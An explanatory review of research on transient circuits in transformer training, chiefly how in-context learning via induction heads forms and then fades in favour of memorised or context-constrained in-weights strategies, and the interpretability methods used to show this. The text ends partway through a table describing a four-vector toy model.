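# Transient circuits that form and then disappear during neural network training

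## What is a transient circuit, and how is one detected?

Training a neural network means adjusting its weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. After each batch of examples, the training procedure computes a loss, which is high when the network assigns little probability to the correct answers, and changes the weights slightly to lower it. A training run repeats this step many thousands or millions of times. Researchers save copies of the weights, called checkpoints, at different points in the run.

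Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to reverse-engineer what a network computes, usually after it has finished training. Their basic unit is the circuit, a set of connected components that together carry out an identifiable computation. A transient circuit drives the network's behaviour at some stage of training and later stops doing so, often while the loss keeps falling. In the best-studied case, small transformers use a circuit to answer from examples in their input before they come to rely on associations in their weights.

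### Transformers and the induction circuit

The transformer, the architecture behind current language models, takes a sequence of tokens (words, pieces of words, or in some experiments images) and represents each one as a vector. The vectors pass through a stack of layers. Each layer reads the vector at every position and adds its result to it, so the final vector is the sum of the original and everything the layers added. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021) named this running sum the residual stream in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*. They describe it as a communication channel that every layer reads from and writes to, but that does no processing itself.

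Attention heads move information between positions, and each layer has several working in parallel. At each position, a head computes a query and compares it with the keys at that position and every earlier one. The head gives more weight to positions whose keys match better, and adds transformed information from them to the stream at the current position. After the last layer, the network converts the final vector into logits, the scores that determine the probability of each possible next token. Most transformers also contain blocks that process each position separately, but many of the small networks in this research lack them.

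The induction circuit uses two of these heads. Take the sequence "A B ... A", where A and B stand for any two tokens. If the pattern repeats, B comes next. Muşat, Pimentel and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* that the second A and the B initially have no information in common. A single attention layer therefore cannot find B by matching. In the first layer, a previous-token head at B's position attends one step back and copies A's identity into the stream at B. In a later layer, an induction head at the second A matches its query against keys that carry "A came before". B's key matches, so the head copies B to the output and raises its logit.

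This procedure does not depend on which tokens A and B are. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an induction head by its behaviour on repeated sequences of random tokens, where memorised word pairs don't help. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token, and it must raise that token's logit. The first criterion is easy to track during training. For the sequence "A 0 B 1 A", *What needs to go right for an induction head?* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2024) defines induction strength as the attention from the final A to 0 minus the attention from the final A to 1.

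### Why the training loss does not show the change

In-context learning (ICL) means solving a task from examples in the input without changing the weights. Olsson and colleagues also use the term more broadly, to mean that later tokens are easier to predict than early ones, but the work on transience mostly concerns the narrower sense. The alternative is in-weights learning (IWL), in which the network answers from associations it stored in its weights during training.

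In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Singh, Chan and colleagues (2023) showed a transformer eight pairs of handwritten characters and labels, followed by one more character to label. Three of the eight pairs came from the same class as the final character, which makes the sequence "bursty", so the network could copy the label from a matching example. Every class also kept the same label throughout training, so the network could instead recall the label from its weights. Both methods gave the right answer on every training sequence, and the loss fell even as the network switched from one to the other.

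Suppose, as an invented example, that a network chooses between two labels. Its logit difference (the correct label's logit minus the other's) is *c* + *w*, where *c* comes from an induction circuit and *w* from stored associations. The loss on a training sequence is then ln(1 + e^−(*c*+*w*)). Early in training, *c* = 4 and *w* = 0, so the loss is 0.018. Later, *w* has grown to 5 while the circuit still contributes 4, and the loss is 0.0001.

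The same network can also be tested on sequences whose context swaps the two labels, with the context's label counted as correct. Copying then raises the logit of the correct label while memory raises the logit of the other, so the logit difference is *c* − *w*. It falls from 4 to −1, and accuracy falls from 100 percent to zero, even though the induction circuit is exactly as strong as before. If the circuit had instead decayed to *c* = 0, accuracy would also be zero, and the training loss, at 0.007, would also be lower than at the start. Neither the accuracy curve nor the loss curve therefore shows whether the circuit decayed.

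Accuracy also hides when the margin shrinks. It stays at 100 percent as *w* grows from 0 to 3.9, even though the margin almost disappears. Heimersheim and Nanda (2024), in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, recommend the logit difference over accuracy in exploratory work for this kind of reason. A measure with a threshold misses large changes that do not cross it, and the whole effect may be attributed to whichever change does.

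A transient circuit in a language model can also be hard to see in the loss, because the loss averages over every kind of text. In *Copying Before Suppression*, Dahiya and Blondin (2026) studied Pythia, a family of open language models with public checkpoints, on sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right continuation is Mary, the name that occurs once. Early in training, the 160-million-parameter model came to favor the repeated name, and at step 2,000 it chose correctly between the two in only 32 percent of cases. Its loss on a fixed sample of text still fell steadily, from 3.73 at step 1,000 to 2.68 at step 10,000, a period that includes both the failure and the recovery.

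### Four senses of "disappear"

Training may have erased the circuit by changing its weights until they no longer carry out the computation. *Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, 2025) gives a clear example in a mathematical toy model. One set of the model's parameters is used only for the in-context strategy. Gradient descent brings those parameters close to their target values and then returns them to zero.

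A circuit's parts can also survive but do something else. In the real transformers of the same study, the second-layer heads kept attending to labels and copying them to the output, but the first-layer heads stopped attending to the previous token and began attending to their own position. The circuit as a whole no longer performed in-context learning.

A circuit can also keep running but be outweighed, as in the invented example. Outweighing is a matter of degree and can overlap with reuse. For example, from roughly 3 million to 20 million training sequences, in-context learning in those transformers coexisted with its eventual replacement while the balance between them shifted.

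Finally, the circuit may be intact but have nothing to trigger it. Elhage and colleagues observed that when the current token has not occurred earlier, an induction head attends to the first token of the sequence and contributes nothing. A working induction circuit therefore cannot be detected on text without repetition. A change elsewhere in the network could have the same effect if it removed the signal that triggers the circuit.

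All four produce the same falling curve on a behavioural test. They differ in what is left in the weights, so recovering the behaviour requires relearning if the circuit was erased, but not if it was outweighed or untriggered.

### Evaluators

An evaluator is a test set built so that only one strategy can answer it correctly. The table shows the main designs, with invented labels. In each one, the network has learned in training that class P has label 7, Q has label 3 and R has label 5, and it is asked for the label of P. Context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL) is a hybrid strategy in which the network uses stored associations to choose, but only among the labels that appear in the context.

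| Sequence | Context | Answer by ICL | Answer by CIWL | Answer by pure IWL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | P 7, Q 3 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| ICL evaluator | P 0, Q 1 | 0 (correct) | a guess | 7 (wrong) |
| IWL evaluator | Q 3, R 5 | no match | 7 is not available | 7 (correct) |
| CIWL evaluator | Q 7, R 5 | no match | 7 (correct) | 7 (correct) |
| Flip evaluator | P 3, Q 7 | 3 (counts as correct) | 7 | 7 |

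A high score on the CIWL evaluator is evidence for the hybrid strategy only when the score on the IWL evaluator is near chance, because pure in-weights learning also produces a high score on the CIWL evaluator. The Flip evaluator measures which strategy dominates, so a model can score zero on it and still have a fully working induction circuit.

Evaluators by design use sequences that differ from anything in the training data, so a low score may mean that a strategy is missing, or only that it does not carry over to the test. Singh and colleagues noticed in 2023 that accuracy on their IWL evaluator rose very slowly even though accuracy on training sequences was 100 percent, and they attributed this to the unfamiliar format.

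### Ablation

Researchers have to intervene inside the network to find out which components a behaviour depends on. Ablation removes one component's contribution, either by setting its output to zero or by replacing it with its average over many inputs. The average is usually better, since zero has no special meaning inside a network. If the behaviour collapses, the component was necessary for it. Ablation can also expose an outweighed circuit. In the invented example, removing the stored associations would return the logit difference on the swapped sequences from −1 to 4.

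If removing a component barely lowers accuracy, that is only weak evidence that the component does little. In the 2024 study of induction heads, Singh and colleagues trained a network with eight heads in its second layer and removed them one at a time. Removing the strongest head lowered accuracy by about one percentage point, and removing any other had almost no effect. This test alone would have suggested that none of the heads mattered much. But they also tested what each head could do with the other seven removed, and the strongest reached 98 percent accuracy.

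*The Hydra Effect* (2023) reported that ablating one attention layer of a language model causes another to compensate within the same forward pass. Heimersheim and Nanda put that compensation at about 70 percent of the lost contribution. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found the same kind of incomplete repair after the removal of single heads. So an ablation that has little effect at a late checkpoint is poor evidence that the component has stopped working, because other components may be compensating for its removal.

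### Activation patching

Activation patching replaces an internal activation with the one that the network produces on a different input. Heimersheim and Nanda use the prompts "The Colosseum is in" and "The Louvre is in". The experimenter saves one component's output from the Louvre run, inserts it into the Colosseum run, and checks whether the answer moves from Rome towards Paris. Because the prompts differ only in the landmark, an effect shows that the component carries information about the landmark, whereas ablating components that handle grammar or the general topic would also change the answer.

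Inserting activations from an altered prompt into a normal run tests whether a component is necessary, while inserting normal activations into the altered run tests whether it is sufficient. If an output requires two components together, damaging either one changes the output, but restoring only one does nothing. If either component is enough, as with backup heads, damaging one does nothing, but restoring one recovers the output. Researchers looking for a circuit that seems to have faded should therefore patch in both directions.

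Repeating a patch at several checkpoints can show that a component's role changes during training. Dahiya and Blondin replaced the residual stream at the second "John" with the stream from a prompt that had a different name there. At step 2,000, this improved the logit difference in favour of Mary from −0.753 to +0.200. In the finished model, the same patch lowered it from +3.790 to −0.333. A random vector of the same length had almost the same effect in both cases, so the experiment shows that the position's role reversed, but not what information was there.

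### Transplanting and freezing weights

Patching acts on a single forward pass, while a weight transplant copies weights from one checkpoint into another checkpoint of the same network, which then computes its own activations as usual. This is the most direct test of whether a part has changed its function during training. Singh and colleagues gave every checkpoint of their 2025 network the second-layer and output weights from the end of training. After the initial phase, in-context learning still rose and fell almost exactly as it had in the original training run, so changes in the second layer could not have caused the fall. When they instead froze the embedding and first-layer weights at one point in training, behaviour stayed the same from then on, whatever the later layers learned. Together, the two results suggest that the second layer was reused while the first layer changed.

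A transplant can also measure how much of a change in behavior one component accounts for. Dahiya and Blondin took the head that lowers the repeated name's logit in the finished model and copied its weights into the early checkpoint where the model did worst. This closed 35 to 68 percent of the gap in logit difference, depending on model size, and reversed the average preference. Other changes accounted for the rest of the gap.

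A failed transplant is harder to interpret. Components that trained together may depend on the particular way each writes to the residual stream, so a working part can fail in a network from another stage because nothing there uses its output. Comparing checkpoints also can't show what happened between two saves, or whether the growth of one part caused the growth of another. To test for causation, Singh and colleagues developed a method in 2024 that holds chosen activations fixed throughout training and records what still forms.

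Erasure is the hardest of the four senses to establish because most of the evidence for it is negative results. The behaviour should stay absent with suitable inputs and with the competing mechanism ablated, and no surviving head should restore it alone. The case would be stronger if putting the old weights back also brought back the behaviour.

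## How was in-context learning found to appear and then fade?

Large language models can learn a task from a few examples in their prompt, although nobody designed their training for that purpose. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) investigated whether the statistics of text partly explain this ability. Words come in bursts. For example, a name that is rare overall may appear five times on one page. A few words are very common and most are rare, and many have more than one meaning. The researchers built these properties into sequences of images, where they could vary one property at a time. A year later, Singh and colleagues ran the same experiment for much longer and found that in-context learning can fade.

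### The 2022 experiment

The images came from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Each character is a class, and each drawing is an exemplar. A 12-layer transformer received eight image-label pairs followed by a query image, and predicted the query's label. In a bursty sequence, three pairs came from the query's class and three from one other class, so the network could not succeed by giving the most frequent label. In a non-bursty sequence, the characters in the eight pairs were random, and the context rarely contained the query's label.

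The test for in-context learning used characters that the network had never seen. Each sequence's context held four drawings of each of two characters, with one character labelled 0 and the other 1 at random. The test for in-weights learning had no matching example in the context, and a guess would be right about once in 1,600 attempts.

ICL was generally stronger when memorising was harder. When 90 percent of the sequences were bursty, raising the number of classes from 100 to 1,600 improved ICL and weakened IWL. Using 20 different drawings per class instead of one fixed image had the same effect. Increasing the share of bursty sequences did too, because it made the context useful more often.

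In some of these runs, ICL declined as training went on, while IWL grew. Chan and colleagues noted the decline, which is easy to explain when the data mixes bursty and non-bursty sequences, because reducing the loss on the non-bursty ones still requires memorising. When every sequence was bursty, ICL showed no sign of fading by step 500,000, when training stopped.

### A hundred times more training

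Singh and colleagues trained models for up to 50 million steps in the all-bursty setting, with 1,600 classes and 20 exemplars per class. ICL peaked after step 500,000 and then slowly declined, while accuracy on the IWL test rose slowly and the training loss kept falling. Both random initialisations gave the same result.

This decline is harder to explain than the one in 2022. The network could solve every training sequence either by copying from the context or by recalling the fixed labels, so no sequence required it to switch from one method to the other.

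The network could not have memorised whole sequences. Singh and colleagues estimated that their procedure could generate more than 10²⁷ of them, and the longest run used only about 1.6 billion, at 32 per step. But there were only 32,000 images, so each had been the query about 500 times by step 500,000 and about 50,000 times by step 50 million. The extra training therefore gave the network many more chances to learn which label went with each image.

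The ICL test compares only the logits for labels 0 and 1, so chance is 50 percent. If the network has memorised that a character's label is 1,043, that memory raises neither logit and should do little to lower the score. The decline in the score therefore suggests that the in-context contribution itself shrank or stopped responding to these sequences, rather than that a growing memory outweighed an intact circuit.

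The Flip evaluator, which swaps the labels of two familiar characters, is a stricter test. Singh and colleagues tried it in shorter runs, on images that a separate, frozen network had already converted to vectors. With 12,800 classes (they rotated and mirrored the characters to get more), accuracy rose above 50 percent and then fell, while the standard test still showed no decline. With 1,600 classes, it never reached 50 percent. The network may therefore start to favor memorized labels over conflicting labels in the context well before accuracy on the standard test falls. In the same runs, the network recalled labels better when the correct one appeared in the context beside an unrelated image, which was an early hint of CIWL.

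### What changes the peak and the decline

Singh and colleagues then varied the network and the data. ICL faded in nearly every setting where it had emerged, but its peak and the speed of its decline differed.

| Change | Peak of ICL | Decline after the peak |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No consistent effect (lower with 18 layers than with 12) | About the same |
| More exemplars per class (10, 15, 20) | Higher | Steeper |
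| More classes | Higher | Gentler |
| Moderate Zipf skew (exponent 1) | Much later | Gentle |
| Extreme Zipf skew (exponent 2) | ICL does not emerge | None to measure |
| Token vectors from LLaMA instead of images | Lower and earlier | Faster |
| Wider embeddings | Higher | Gentler |

More exemplars and more classes both raise the peak of ICL, but they have opposite effects on its decline, so a high peak does not mean that ICL will last. Singh and colleagues compared the two at a fixed total of 256,000 image-label pairs, training one network on 12,800 classes with 20 exemplars each and another on 1,600 classes with 160 exemplars each. ICL peaked higher and declined more gently in the network with more classes. The researchers suggest that this is because each class appears less often, giving the network fewer chances to learn its label.

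Under Zipf skew, a class's frequency is proportional to *x*^−α, where *x* is its rank and the most common class has rank 1. At α = 0 all classes are equally common. With 1,600 classes and α = 1, the most common class makes up about 13 percent of the data, and the rarest is about eight times rarer than it would be without skew. The network can memorise the common classes early but needs the context for rare ones. At α = 2 a single class makes up about 61 percent of the data, and the network can handle most sequences from memory alone.

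In 2022, Chan and colleagues found that ICL and IWL could coexist at α = 1, which is roughly the skew of word frequencies in natural languages. They measured this between steps 400,000 and 500,000. The longer runs suggest that this coexistence was a temporary stage of training that lasts longer under skewed data. Singh and colleagues thought this might explain why nobody had reported fading in large language models.

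Singh and colleagues tested whether ICL faded only with images by using token vectors from LLaMA, a family of language models from Meta. They grouped similar vectors into 3,200 classes of five. One class contained the tokens for Britain, England, Madrid, Spanish and Espagne. They made two such datasets for each of four model sizes, and ICL faded on all eight, though with one initialisation it never emerged.

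These results provide little evidence about language itself, because the sequences were still pairs of items and arbitrary labels, without grammar or meaning. The faster decline also does not show that language makes ICL less stable, since these datasets had half as many item-label pairs as the Omniglot ones, and the vectors stayed fixed during training.

### The first evidence of competition

Singh and colleagues suspected that the circuits for in-context learning (ICL) and in-weights learning (IWL) compete for space in the residual stream. If so, a wider stream, with more numbers at each position, should let them coexist for longer. ICL did peak higher and decline more gently in wider networks.

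But wider networks might simply be better at ICL. To check this, they trained networks of different widths on two kinds of data, each solvable by only one strategy. In the ICL-only data, the labels changed from sequence to sequence, so memorizing them didn't help. In the IWL-only data, the context never contained the query's class. Extra width consistently improved learning on the IWL-only data, but not on the ICL-only data.

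The controls make it less likely that ICL lasted longer because width improved ICL directly. They also count against the simple explanation that the two circuits developed independently and memorisation overtook ICL, since width helped memorisation and should then have made ICL fade sooner. Competition for space in the residual stream fits both results. The evidence is still indirect, because width affects the whole network and the experiment did not show that the two circuits used the same part of the residual stream.

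### Experiments in which in-context learning persists

In *Toward Understanding In-Context vs. In-Weight Learning* (2024), Bryan Chan, Chen and colleagues found conditions under which ICL does not disappear. In their basic synthetic task, each input was a point near the centre of one of ten classes, five common and five rare. The context held a single labelled example, which came from the query's class in 90 percent of the sequences. To test for ICL, they shifted the labels, so that a network relying on memory would give the wrong answer.

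Researchers trained separate two-layer transformers on datasets of different sizes, up to about a million sequences. In-context learning (ICL) appeared with smaller datasets and disappeared with larger ones, and it disappeared at smaller dataset sizes for common classes than for rare ones. To measure how well memorization alone worked, the researchers also trained a reference network on data where the context never helped. The main network lost ICL at about the dataset size where this reference network began to perform as well as one that always had a relevant example in its context. When the researchers added enough noise to the inputs, the reference network never reached that level and ICL did not fade.

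These curves compare different networks, not stages of one training run. But Bryan Chan and colleagues also followed single networks through 100,000 updates on Omniglot, with 20 common characters and 1,603 rare ones. They saw ICL on the rare characters rise and then fall, but never detected it on the common ones. A common character appeared as often in the first 200 updates as a rare one did in all 100,000, so any ICL on common characters may have vanished too early to detect.

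The context did not help in a tenth of these sequences, so memory had an advantage, as it did in the mixed data of 2022. Bryan Chan and colleagues removed that advantage in two further experiments. Every context included a relevant example, the inputs had no noise, and training continued for millions of steps. ICL persisted throughout training on the synthetic task. On Omniglot, where one of the two examples in the context was relevant, it weakened after a few million steps but did not vanish.

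The Omniglot result broadly agrees with the 2023 finding. The synthetic result seems to contradict it, but the synthetic task requires much less use of the context. The context contains only one example, which is always relevant, so the network only has to copy its label. It never has to match the query to the right example, which is the central step of an induction circuit. The test also cannot distinguish ICL from CIWL, because with only one label in the context, choosing among the context's labels is the same as copying.

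A related experiment used four examples in the context and varied how many came from the query's class. When only one did, the networks memorised the labels instead of learning ICL, even though the context always contained the answer. When all four did, the networks used the context and did not switch to memory. The difficulty of finding the answer in the context therefore affects which strategy a network learns.

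Bryan Chan and colleagues also tried to weaken ICL in a real language model, Google's Gemini Nano 1, which has 1.8 billion parameters. They fine-tuned it on the answers to eight questions about where people live, for example that Kaitlyn lives in Kingston. They then told it that each person lived in the invented city of Kjheergg and asked again. The original model answered Kjheergg all eight times. The fine-tuned model answered Kjheergg four times, the memorised city twice, and another name twice. Newly memorised facts can therefore override the context. However, none of the fine-tuning prompts contained the answer, so the experiment does not show that ICL fades when the training prompts do contain it.

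### A replication with one attention layer

In *Softmax > Linear*, Dragutinović, Saxe and Singh (2025) reproduced the fading in a different task and a much smaller network. Each context contained 30 labelled points on a sphere, six from each of five classes. Each point belonged to the class whose hidden vector was nearest. The network had to classify one more point.

For this experiment, the researchers reused *m* fixed sets of class vectors throughout training, because the network could not memorise the labels if every context had new vectors. They measured ICL on contexts with freshly drawn vectors.

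- With *m* = 2, the network went almost directly to the memorised solution, and accuracy on new vectors stayed low.
- With *m* = 4, 8 or 16, ICL appeared and then faded.
- With *m* = 512 or 2,048, ICL was more persistent over the two million training steps.

At *m* = 16, accuracy on the familiar sets kept improving while accuracy on new ones fell. When accuracy on new sets peaked, the attention weights resembled a solution that Dragutinović and colleagues had constructed by hand, in which the labels of points closer to the query count for more, but this resemblance was gone by the end of training.

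The network had only one attention layer, followed by a block that processes each position separately. In this task a single token holds both a point and its label, so one layer can compare the points and copy the labels without a previous-token head. Fading therefore does not depend on the two-layer induction circuit. The memorised solution uses the context as well as the weights, because the same point can have different labels in different sets and the network has to identify which set applies.

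### Which conditions separate fading from persistence

Much of the evidence fits the idea that whether ICL forms and lasts depends on how hard the answers are to memorise compared with how hard they are to find in the context. When memorising is very easy, as with two sets of class vectors or a Zipf exponent of 2, ICL barely forms. When memorising is possible but slow, ICL forms first and fades later. More classes, rarer classes and noisier inputs delay the decline, in some cases beyond the end of training. ICL persists in the synthetic task with one relevant example, where the ten classes are easy to memorise but copying the only label is at least as easy.

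Training sequences that can only be solved from memory also push a transformer towards IWL. ICL can fade without them, as Singh and colleagues found, but they may explain a result that the comparison alone does not. When Bryan Chan and colleagues added heavy noise to the Omniglot images, the network relying on memory never did better than the one with relevant contexts, yet the main transformer still lost ICL. A tenth of its training sequences had no useful context, and learning to answer those from memory may have changed how it answered the rest.

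Every report of persistence also depends on how long the researchers trained. The all-bursty Omniglot network of 2022 looked stable at 500,000 steps, before its ICL had peaked. In the persistent cases from 2024 and 2025, ICL lasted for millions of steps, but neither study shows that it would last indefinitely.

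## What replaces in-context learning inside the network?

One hint from the long training runs of 2023 about what replaces in-context learning was that, after it faded, the network recalled a memorised label better when that label appeared somewhere in the context. In 2025, Singh and colleagues followed this up in a network small enough to analyse in detail. They found that the final strategy combines memory with context and reuses half of the circuit that in-context learning had relied on.

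### A smaller version of the experiment

The network is an attention-only transformer with two layers of eight heads, and it represents each token with 64 numbers. Each training sequence has five tokens: two image-label pairs and a query image. One pair comes from the query's class and the other from a different class. The images are again Omniglot characters, in 12,800 classes with 20 drawings each. As in the 2023 work, the network can label the query either from the context or from memory.

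ICL rises and falls in this network too. Different random initial weights shift the timing but not the overall course, and the order of the training data makes almost no difference. But ICL did not emerge when Singh and colleagues replaced the network's learned position vectors with either of two other standard schemes, perhaps because those make previous-token heads harder to learn in such a small network. With 1,600 classes, ICL appeared more weakly and never became the dominant strategy, and when each of those classes also had only five drawings, it did not appear at all.

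Singh and colleagues make most of the tests comparable by restricting the network's answer to the two labels in the context, so random guessing scores 50 percent. On the Flip evaluator, which swaps the two labels, accuracy first rises as ICL becomes dominant. It then falls through 50 percent, where the two strategies are equally strong, and ends at zero. Accuracy on the CIWL evaluator rises to nearly 100 percent over the same period.

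### The final strategy

Suppose class P has label 24 in training, Q has 37 and R has 41. A CIWL sequence might pair a drawing of Q with 24 and a drawing of R with 41, then end with a drawing of P for the network to label. The context has no other drawing of P to match, so a network that relies on ICL must guess. A network that has stored something about P's label can choose 24 over 41. At the end of training, the network chose the correct label on 98.7 percent of these sequences.

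Pure in-weights learning would do just as well, so Singh and colleagues also tested the network on sequences without the correct label, letting it choose from all 12,800 labels. Even after training 16 times as long as in the main run, it was right only 0.08 percent of the time, compared with about 0.008 percent for guessing. The network had stored enough about P to pick its label over one alternative, but could not reliably produce the label when it was missing from the sequence.

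The training data help explain this. Singh (2025) points out in *Learning dynamics of emergent in-context learning in transformers* that every training sequence contains the correct label in its context. The network only has to choose between two labels, so a stored association far too weak to pick one label out of 12,800 may still be strong enough to pick the right one.

The network has a weak form of pure in-weights learning. When Singh and colleagues removed all the attention heads, the query image could still affect the output directly, and the network scored the correct label above the alternative on 62.5 percent of CIWL sequences. When they instead removed this direct path and kept the heads, accuracy fell only to 96.7 percent, so nearly all of the network's accuracy on these sequences comes from the attention heads.

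Pure in-weights learning may play a larger part in ordinary transformers. When Singh and colleagues added MLP blocks, which process each position separately, the results in their main setting were similar, but pure in-weights learning became much stronger in a setting with few classes and few drawings. With 12,800 classes and five drawings each, ICL faded and then returned. They used attention-only networks for their main analysis because they could not tell which strategy the larger networks would end up using.

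### Layer 2 finds a label and copies it

In the finished network, each layer 2 head attends from the query image mostly to the label that the query's class had in training, regardless of which image is next to that label in the context. The head then copies the label to the output. Elhage and colleagues had earlier named this kind of pattern a skip-trigram because it links three tokens that need not be adjacent: an earlier label, the current query, and the same label as the next token.

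Attention patterns alone do not prove that the heads produce the answer this way, so Singh and colleagues set the attention themselves. They left one layer 2 head active at a time and split its attention between the correct and incorrect labels in different proportions. For each head, accuracy rose almost exactly in step with the share of attention on the correct label, so where the head attends determines what the network answers. Layer 1 heads have almost no direct effect on the output, since cutting their direct connection to it lowered accuracy only from 98.7 to 98.5 percent.

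On average, all eight heads attend to the correct label, but none puts more than about 80 percent of its attention there. On individual sequences, two heads can behave quite differently. Sharpening one head's attention makes that head more accurate on its own but often makes the whole network less accurate. Singh and colleagues suggest that the heads store the 12,800 associations in superposition, meaning in overlapping patterns spread across the heads, because each head has only eight dimensions. They describe the evidence as preliminary. If they are right, no single head holds the association for class P, and removing heads one by one would not locate it.

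### Layer 1 decides which label layer 2 finds

A one-layer transformer trained on the same data learned CIWL equally well and never showed ICL. But the two-layer network's version of CIWL fails without layer 1.

A layer 2 head compares queries with keys and copies information, called values, from the positions that match. To find out what layer 1 contributes, Singh and colleagues removed its contribution to the queries, keys or values, one at a time, and left the other two as they were in the intact network.

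| Layer 1 input removed from | Accuracy on CIWL sequences |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 98.7% |
| Queries | 95.4% |
| Values | 59.3% |
| Keys | 57.5% |

Without layer 1's input to layer 2's keys or values, accuracy is not far above the 50 percent expected from guessing. Layer 2 computes its queries at the image that needs a label, and its keys and values at the positions it might copy from. Layer 1 therefore mainly prepares the labels in the context so that layer 2 can find and copy them.

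In an induction circuit, previous-token heads in layer 1 add each image's identity to the label that follows. Once the layer 1 heads attend to their own position instead, they can only add a transformed copy of the label, with no information about the image before it. Singh and colleagues believe this gives each label a vector resembling a typical image of its class, which the query image can then match, but they could not verify this directly.

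In a Flip sequence, both labels in the context are the reverse of those in training. For example, the context might be "P 37, Q 24", with another drawing of P as the query.

| Step | Under ICL | Under CIWL |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, at label 37 | Copies the identity of P from the image before it | Adds what the weights associate with 37, which is Q |
| Layer 1, at label 24 | Copies the identity of Q from the image before it | Adds what the weights associate with 24, which is P |
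| Layer 2, at the query | Matches P with label 37 | Matches P with label 24 |
| Output | 37 | 24 |

In both columns, layer 2 copies the label whose key matches the query, but layer 1 has changed what the keys contain. On Flip sequences, the induction strength of the layer 2 heads starts positive and turns negative, because their attention moves from the label beside the matching image to the label learned in training.

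The experiments with transplanted and frozen weights described earlier support this account, but they treated the embedding and layer 1 as one unit, so they cannot isolate the effect of the layer 1 heads. Singh and colleagues got better evidence by ablating the three layer 1 heads that attended to the previous token, at checkpoints around the peak of ICL. Accuracy on the ICL evaluator fell to chance.

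ICL must also be able to fade in other ways. It disappeared in the one-layer network that Dragutinović and colleagues trained, even though that network had no earlier layer of heads whose role could change.

### Why ICL forms in the first place

The change in layer 1 explains why ICL disappears, but not why it appears in a network that ends up using CIWL. The network does not need to learn ICL before CIWL. When Singh and colleagues prevented layer 1 heads from attending to the previous token throughout training, ICL never appeared, and CIWL developed at nearly its usual pace.

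ICL might also emerge by luck, if the random initial weights happened to lie close to an induction circuit. To test this, Singh and colleagues retrained the network from the same initial weights with the three previous-token heads switched off from the beginning. ICL still emerged, slightly later, and faded a little more slowly, so other heads must have taken over the role.

Initial weights can still determine which form ICL takes. In *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026) studied simplified transformers in which several in-context circuits can solve the same task. They found that the initial weights determine which circuit becomes dominant, with sharp boundaries between the weights that lead to one circuit and those that lead to another. This is compatible with the ablation result because all the circuits they compared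 use the context.

Singh and colleagues favour the explanation that ICL can use parts that the network is already building for CIWL. Their first evidence came from "ICL-only" data, in which labels change from sequence to sequence, so only ICL works. Learning stalled for a long time at a loss near ln 2 (about 0.69), which they identify as the loss from guessing between the two labels in the context. But ICL had emerged quickly on the ordinary data, where it was optional.

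They then repeated the ICL-only training, but copied the layer 2 and output weights from the end of the ordinary run and kept them fixed while the rest of the network trained. ICL formed rapidly, even though the copied weights came from a network that no longer used it. Because layer 2 already worked, the network only had to learn the earlier part of the induction circuit.

The weakness of this result is that the borrowed weights had belonged to an induction circuit earlier in training and might have retained something from it. Singh and colleagues therefore trained another network only on CIWL sequences, where the context never contains a matching image, so ICL cannot help. They started it from the same initial weights as the network that would receive its layer 2, so that the transplant would not fail just because the two networks used the residual stream differently.

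Layer 2 weights saved between about 10 million and 32 million sequences into this run allowed ICL to form on the ICL-only data, while earlier and later ones did not. The earlier weights had presumably not yet learned to find and copy labels, and Singh and colleagues think the later ones had become too specialised for CIWL. Because this network had never used ICL, the experiment is stronger evidence that CIWL can help ICL to form, though it also shows that the help is temporary.

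In the two experiments with borrowed weights, layer 2 from the end of the ordinary run still worked for ICL, but layer 2 from the end of the CIWL-only run did not, and this difference remains unexplained. The ICL phase of the ordinary run may have changed layer 2 in a way that lasted. Alternatively, ordinary sequences may have kept layer 2 usable for ICL, because the correct label is always next to an image of the right class. Borrowing layer 2 from the network in which previous-token attention was impossible could distinguish these explanations, since that network was trained on ordinary sequences but never used ICL.

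ICL and CIWL compete in layer 1. A head's attention from any one position sums to one, so it cannot put most of its attention on both the preceding image and the label itself. Different heads could in principle specialise in different strategies, and for part of training the network does use both. But it keeps shifting towards CIWL, and once CIWL has fully formed, switching the network to ordinary data does not lead it to develop ICL.

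Singh and colleagues call this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory for rivals who also help each other. They propose that ICL appears temporarily because it lowers the loss on the training data, lies close to the path towards CIWL, and forms faster than CIWL. The need for ICL to form faster would explain why it never appeared with 1,600 classes and five drawings each. Those associations are easier to store, so CIWL may form first.

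### A toy model with four vectors

Singh and colleagues reduced this account to a problem with four vectors, a, b, c and d, which gradient descent tries to bring to their targets a⋆, b⋆, c⋆ and d⋆. The vector a stands for the layer 1 behaviour that ICL needs, and d for the layer 1 behaviour that CIWL needs. Both strategies share b and c, which stand for the parts of layer 2. The loss is

L = (‖a⋆⊗b⋆⊗c⋆ − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d⋆⊗b⋆⊗c⋆ − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

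The tensor product a⊗b⊗c is the array of all products of one entry from a, one from b and one from c, and ‖·‖² is the sum of an array's squared entries. In the simulations, Singh and colleagues also scale each squared norm by the size of its array.

The first bracket contains the ICL error, and the factor after it is the CIWL error. Singh compares the tensor product within each strategy to a logical AND, because all three vectors have to be right together. Multiplying the two errors acts as an OR, since either strategy can reduce the product. The constant μ leaves some loss even when ICL is perfect, which gives CIWL an advantage in the long run. The last term penalises having both a and d, and α sets its strength.

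Singh and colleagues set μ and α to 0.1. They gave a, b and c 20 entries each and d 160 entries, because larger vectors take longer to learn. All entries start at random values.

The losses are easy to work out if every target has length one and the shared vectors b and c have already reached their targets.

| Learned so far | ICL error | CIWL error | Penalty | Total loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither a nor d | 1 | 1 | 0 | (1 + 0.1) × 1 = 1.1 |
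| Only a (ICL) | 0 | 1 | 0 | (0 + 0.1) × 1 = 0.1 |
| Only d (CIWL) | 1 | 0 | 0 | (1 + 0.1) × 0 = 0 |
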